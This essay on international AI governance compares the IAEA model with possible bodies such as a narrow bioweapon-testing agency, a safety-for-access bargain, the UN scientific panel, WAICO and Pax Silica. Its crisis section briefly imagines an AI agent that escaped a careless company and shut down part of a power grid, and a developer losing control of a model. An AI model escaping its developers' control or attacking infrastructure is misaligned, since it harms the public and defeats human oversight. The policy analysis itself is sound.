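Governments share enough concerns to support a small agency, but not one that sends inspectors into American and Chinese AI laboratories. They could probably agree to report serious AI incidents to each other and to use the same tests for a few dangers, with each country testing its own companies. The international bodies that exist in late 2026 mostly do other work, such as training engineers or securing chip supplies, and none inspects frontier models.

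### Why the IAEA has two tasks

The IAEA's Statute took effect in 1957, during the Cold War, and both the United States and the Soviet Union joined the agency. The Statute gives it two tasks: helping members use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and checking that they don't use this help to build weapons. Governments could join for either one without agreeing on which mattered more.

The inspections were also limited at first. Under the Statute, the agency could inspect projects it had helped and others that governments chose to open to it. Most countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

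This history suggests that governments with different harm rankings can share an agency if each gets something it wants, and that it can start with weak authority and gain more later. But the parallel with AI fails in several ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers would have little to inspect, because American and Chinese companies build most of the frontier models.

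Nuclear suppliers could refuse to sell a reactor to a country that rejected inspections. AI suppliers have less leverage, since any government can download a capable Chinese open model without promising anything. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, but they have no equally simple way to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

### Four possible designs

The table compares four kinds of international body. The entries on who would refuse are judgements based on what governments have said and done so far.

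| Design | Who gains most | Who would probably refuse | What it would inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow agency for one extreme harm | Countries that an attack could reach, and rivals who want reassurance | Washington, if tests were compulsory; Beijing, if foreigners could examine its models | How much models help people cause that harm |
| A bargain that trades safety duties for access to AI | Developing countries | Washington, and perhaps Beijing | Models, and the data centres the agency helped to equip |
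| A scientific body that assesses but can't rule | Governments with few AI experts | Hardly anyone | Nothing, since it only reviews evidence |
| Several overlapping clubs | The leading powers and their chosen partners | Nobody needs to, because a government can stay out | Whatever the members of each club agree, which so far is very little |

### A narrow agency

A narrow agency could start with terrorists' use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, one of the best-defined harms that could kill many people. Members would first agree which models to test, perhaps based on the computing power used to train them. Evaluators would then measure how much each model helped amateurs carry out difficult laboratory steps with harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials. If a model helped more than an agreed amount, its developer would have to add safeguards and pass the test before releasing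 it. The agency would need to keep its test questions secret, because publishing them could guide terrorists and let developers train their models to pass.

This agency could work with few members. A country such as Malawi would have little reason to pay for it, but would be safer even if it never joined.

The main obstacle is access, because China doesn't want outsiders examining its companies' models and the United States doesn't want a treaty to bind its own companies. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited coordination is still possible in narrow areas.

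National testing could avoid part of this problem. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In July a Chinese government research institute invited organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating models. If both countries used the same test, each could test its own companies' models and exchange the scores without letting foreigners into its laboratories.

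Each government would still have to believe the other's scores. This would be easier for the Americans because many leading Chinese models are open, so American evaluators could download them and repeat the test. Chinese evaluators couldn't do that with closed American models, so Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, such as supervised access to a closed model after its release.

### A bargain over safety and access

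The design closest to the IAEA is a bargain in which governments accept safety duties in return for help with AI. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the UN, in which governments would negotiate risks, benefits and rules together in one framework with six annexes. One annex would contain thresholds for disclosing information about frontier models and a common way of testing them. Another would cover regional centres, shared computing power, data in many languages and a voluntary fund.

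Linking these subjects would give developing countries a reason to care about testing AI models for bioweapon risks, and rich countries a reason to pay for computing power. But the countries that most want help are mostly not the ones that need inspecting. Suppose the agency sold Kenya 2,000 AI chips cheaply in return for letting inspectors check who rented them. The inspectors would learn little about the most dangerous models, because American and Chinese companies train those elsewhere. The United States and China would have to take on most of the safety duties, and the agency could offer them little technology they don't already have.

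Washington might still value inspections in Kenya, because they could show whether Chinese companies were renting advanced chips there to get around American export controls. But Beijing would then see the agency as an enforcer of those controls and would have good reason to stay out, so this version of the bargain could not win over both countries.

The agency would also need a lot of money. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. A $1 billion fund would equal about 17 hours of that spending. The fund could still train many engineers and pay for datasets in neglected languages, but it wouldn't close the gap in computing power.

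### A scientific body without powers

The UN already has a scientific body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel, which has a three-year remit and publishes a report every year. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel covers every family of harm, so governments didn't have to agree on a ranking before creating it.

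The panel is most useful to governments that can't afford their own experts. But it can't order a company to test a model or hand over documents. In a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants complained that outsiders see little of how frontier laboratories manage risks, except what the companies choose to publish. The panel acknowledges in its own report that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

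The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's forum for governments to discuss the panel's findings. The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the panel by consensus in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva, and the next will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The Dialogue has very little power. Governments don't negotiate treaties there, it lasts two days a year, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, as Camelli and de Mooij point out. The General Assembly has so far approved only the New York session. Most governments use the Dialogue to talk about exclusion, but it could also help with harm to children, which they define more precisely. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on AI and child safety, and the panel is preparing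 a brief on the same subject.

The panel could help governments agree on facts, such as how often a model helps amateurs complete a laboratory procedure. It can't settle how much risk governments should accept or who should bear the cost of reducing it.

### Clubs with different fears

China and the United States have each formed a group of countries focused on a harm that worries either its partners or itself. China's group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is based in Shanghai and focuses mainly on exclusion. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026, and eight more had signed by the end of the month. The signatories listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia.

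The treaty covers only civilian AI. Its purposes include narrowing the AI divide and addressing risks together, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Members will cooperate on training, technical standards and open-source models, and the organization will match countries that need AI services with others that can supply them. He does not list inspection among its functions.

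The treaty takes effect once three countries ratify it. Members are supposed to decide by consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. If all 37 signatories ratified, 25 would make a quorum and as few as 17 votes could pass a decision. China therefore has no formal veto, though it will have a lot of influence as the host and the member with by far the strongest AI industry.

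Ten of WAICO's 29 founders are African, so some participants in the July discussion were wrong to say it had few African members. They also dismissed it as being for show, and they had a point about its lack of firm commitments. At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*. If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get fewer than eight a year.

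Pax Silica, the American-led group, mainly addresses dependence on rivals for chips and rare minerals. It began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU. The State Department plans to fund a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals by recording where they come from, starting with Panama's ports and customs. The system's purpose is commercial, but an international inspector would also need a reliable record of where AI chips go.

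Several participants questioned what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has no public plan. After the US government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, many members apparently want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. If so, America's partners and many developing countries share a fear that a foreign government could switch off technology they depend on.

A country can belong to both clubs. Kazakhstan is a founding signatory of WAICO and has also joined Pax Silica. Countries can gain when two powers compete for them, at least until one power demands that they choose. But neither club includes both the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, so neither can set a common rule for both countries.

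The G20, a group of large economies, includes both countries. The United States hosted its innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. In their consensus statement (G20, 2026), the ministers said they wanted AI to be secure and trustworthy but named no extreme risks. They called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), under which governments should apply existing rules first, regulate only where those leave gaps, and consider what people lose when adoption is delayed. Slow innovation is the harm that gets the most attention in both texts.

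| Body | Main harm it addresses | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | All of them, through better evidence | Publish assessments |
| UN Global Dialogue | Mostly exclusion | Bring governments together to talk |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Exclusion | Organise training, standards and technology sharing |
| Pax Silica | Dependence on rivals' supply chains | Coordinate investment and fund projects |
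| G20 innovation ministers | Slow innovation and adoption | Agree on nonbinding principles |

### Who would support a global body?

The United States rejects any global body with power over AI. It still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Global Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. Washington might accept a body that only exchanged test methods or incident reports, both of which it has already discussed with Beijing.

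China supports a larger role for the UN. At the G20 meeting, Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua called for the UN to be the main channel for AI standards (Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026)). That channel has no inspectors, so China gives up nothing by supporting it. The support would mean more if Beijing also said what a UN body could check inside Chinese companies.

The EU has more to gain from binding global rules than the United States or China, since developers who sell there must already assess extreme risks. In Geneva it asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But its decision to join Pax Silica suggests it also wants a secure place in American supply chains.

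Most developing countries want decisions on AI to go through the UN, and many are wary of both Chinese and American suppliers. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Tanzania is developing a national system on which start-ups can use either Chinese or American models, while Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM computer. A US State Department spokesperson warned that Chinese offers of partnership "give way to dependency". After the Fable 5 hold, developing countries could say the same of American offers. A UN body that helped them switch between suppliers would address their worries about depending on either country.

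Britain has made the newest proposal. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency next year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
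- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal puts loss of control first, which is unusual for a head of government. A recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said seemed to have involved AI tools, may be part of the reason. The government has backed its concern with another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

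The compact is still far from an agreement. Burnham hasn't said whose experts would check developers, and this vagueness could help at first, because Washington and Beijing might each accept checks by their own institutes. But he will need the support of a group whose ministers have just endorsed national sovereignty and faster adoption. His statement that "elected governments" must shape AI's future would be awkward for China to sign. None of the guardrails would give India, Indonesia or South Africa computing power, though Burnham did offer other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, which should show whether the compact contains anything an inspector could measure.

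### Is one framework necessary?

Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that a single framework for AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary". The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing published the article but doesn't present it as its own position. Dong observes that nuclear weapons have measurable effects such as blast and radiation, but nobody can prove to everyone which AI danger is greatest, so governments and companies compete to define the risk in ways that suit them. American talk of frontier models, for example, presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

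Dong concludes that governments should stop trying to agree on one comprehensive system and instead run different systems side by side, as "competitive governance laboratories", and learn from the results. Much of what has happened since fits this approach. WAICO, Pax Silica and the EU's AI Act all exist without a shared ranking of harms, and other governments can watch how the EU's rules on hiring software work before copying them.

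The best reply is that governments can learn from experiments only if people can survive and contain the failures. A country that regulates hiring software badly harms its own job applicants, and other governments can avoid the mistake, but if it mishandles bioweapon risks, people everywhere may catch the disease. Governments therefore need a minimum standard for harms that spread across borders, though they don't need one framework for everything.

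Dong also overstates how freely governments can define a danger. They can argue about which harm matters most, but whether a model breaks into a test network is a matter of fact. The American example is weaker now too, because the US government talks much less about existential risk even though American companies still lead the field and would presumably still benefit from defining the danger that way.

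### Must governments wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or principles can overcome the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when doing nothing becomes too damaging, for example after AI failures freeze financial markets. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to binding agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks. Such a shock can weaken opposition and force leaders to decide quickly, but the opportunity doesn't last long. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was probably too small to test this argument.

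But a crisis can also divide governments. The same paper describes the response to COVID-19 as disjointed. An AI crisis could divide governments more, because they may not know who caused it. Suppose an AI agent running on a Chinese open model shuts down part of the American power grid. For weeks, the US government might not know whether the Chinese government ordered the attack, a criminal downloaded the model, or the agent escaped from a careless company. It might retaliate with sanctions or an attack long before anyone proposed a treaty.

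Past crises also give governments little reason to wait for another, since Chatham House finds that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms rather than create new ones. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on red lines, give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers and set up direct lines between capitals. Governments could do most of this without a crisis, so the paper is much less pessimistic than its main argument suggests.

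The IAEA had existed for 29 years when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and its members adopted two conventions within five months. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident if the radioactive release could cross a border and affect their safety. Governments could accept that duty without agreeing about nuclear power, and they could adopt a similar one for AI now. If a developer lost control of a model, its country would have to warn any other country whose computers the model might reach.
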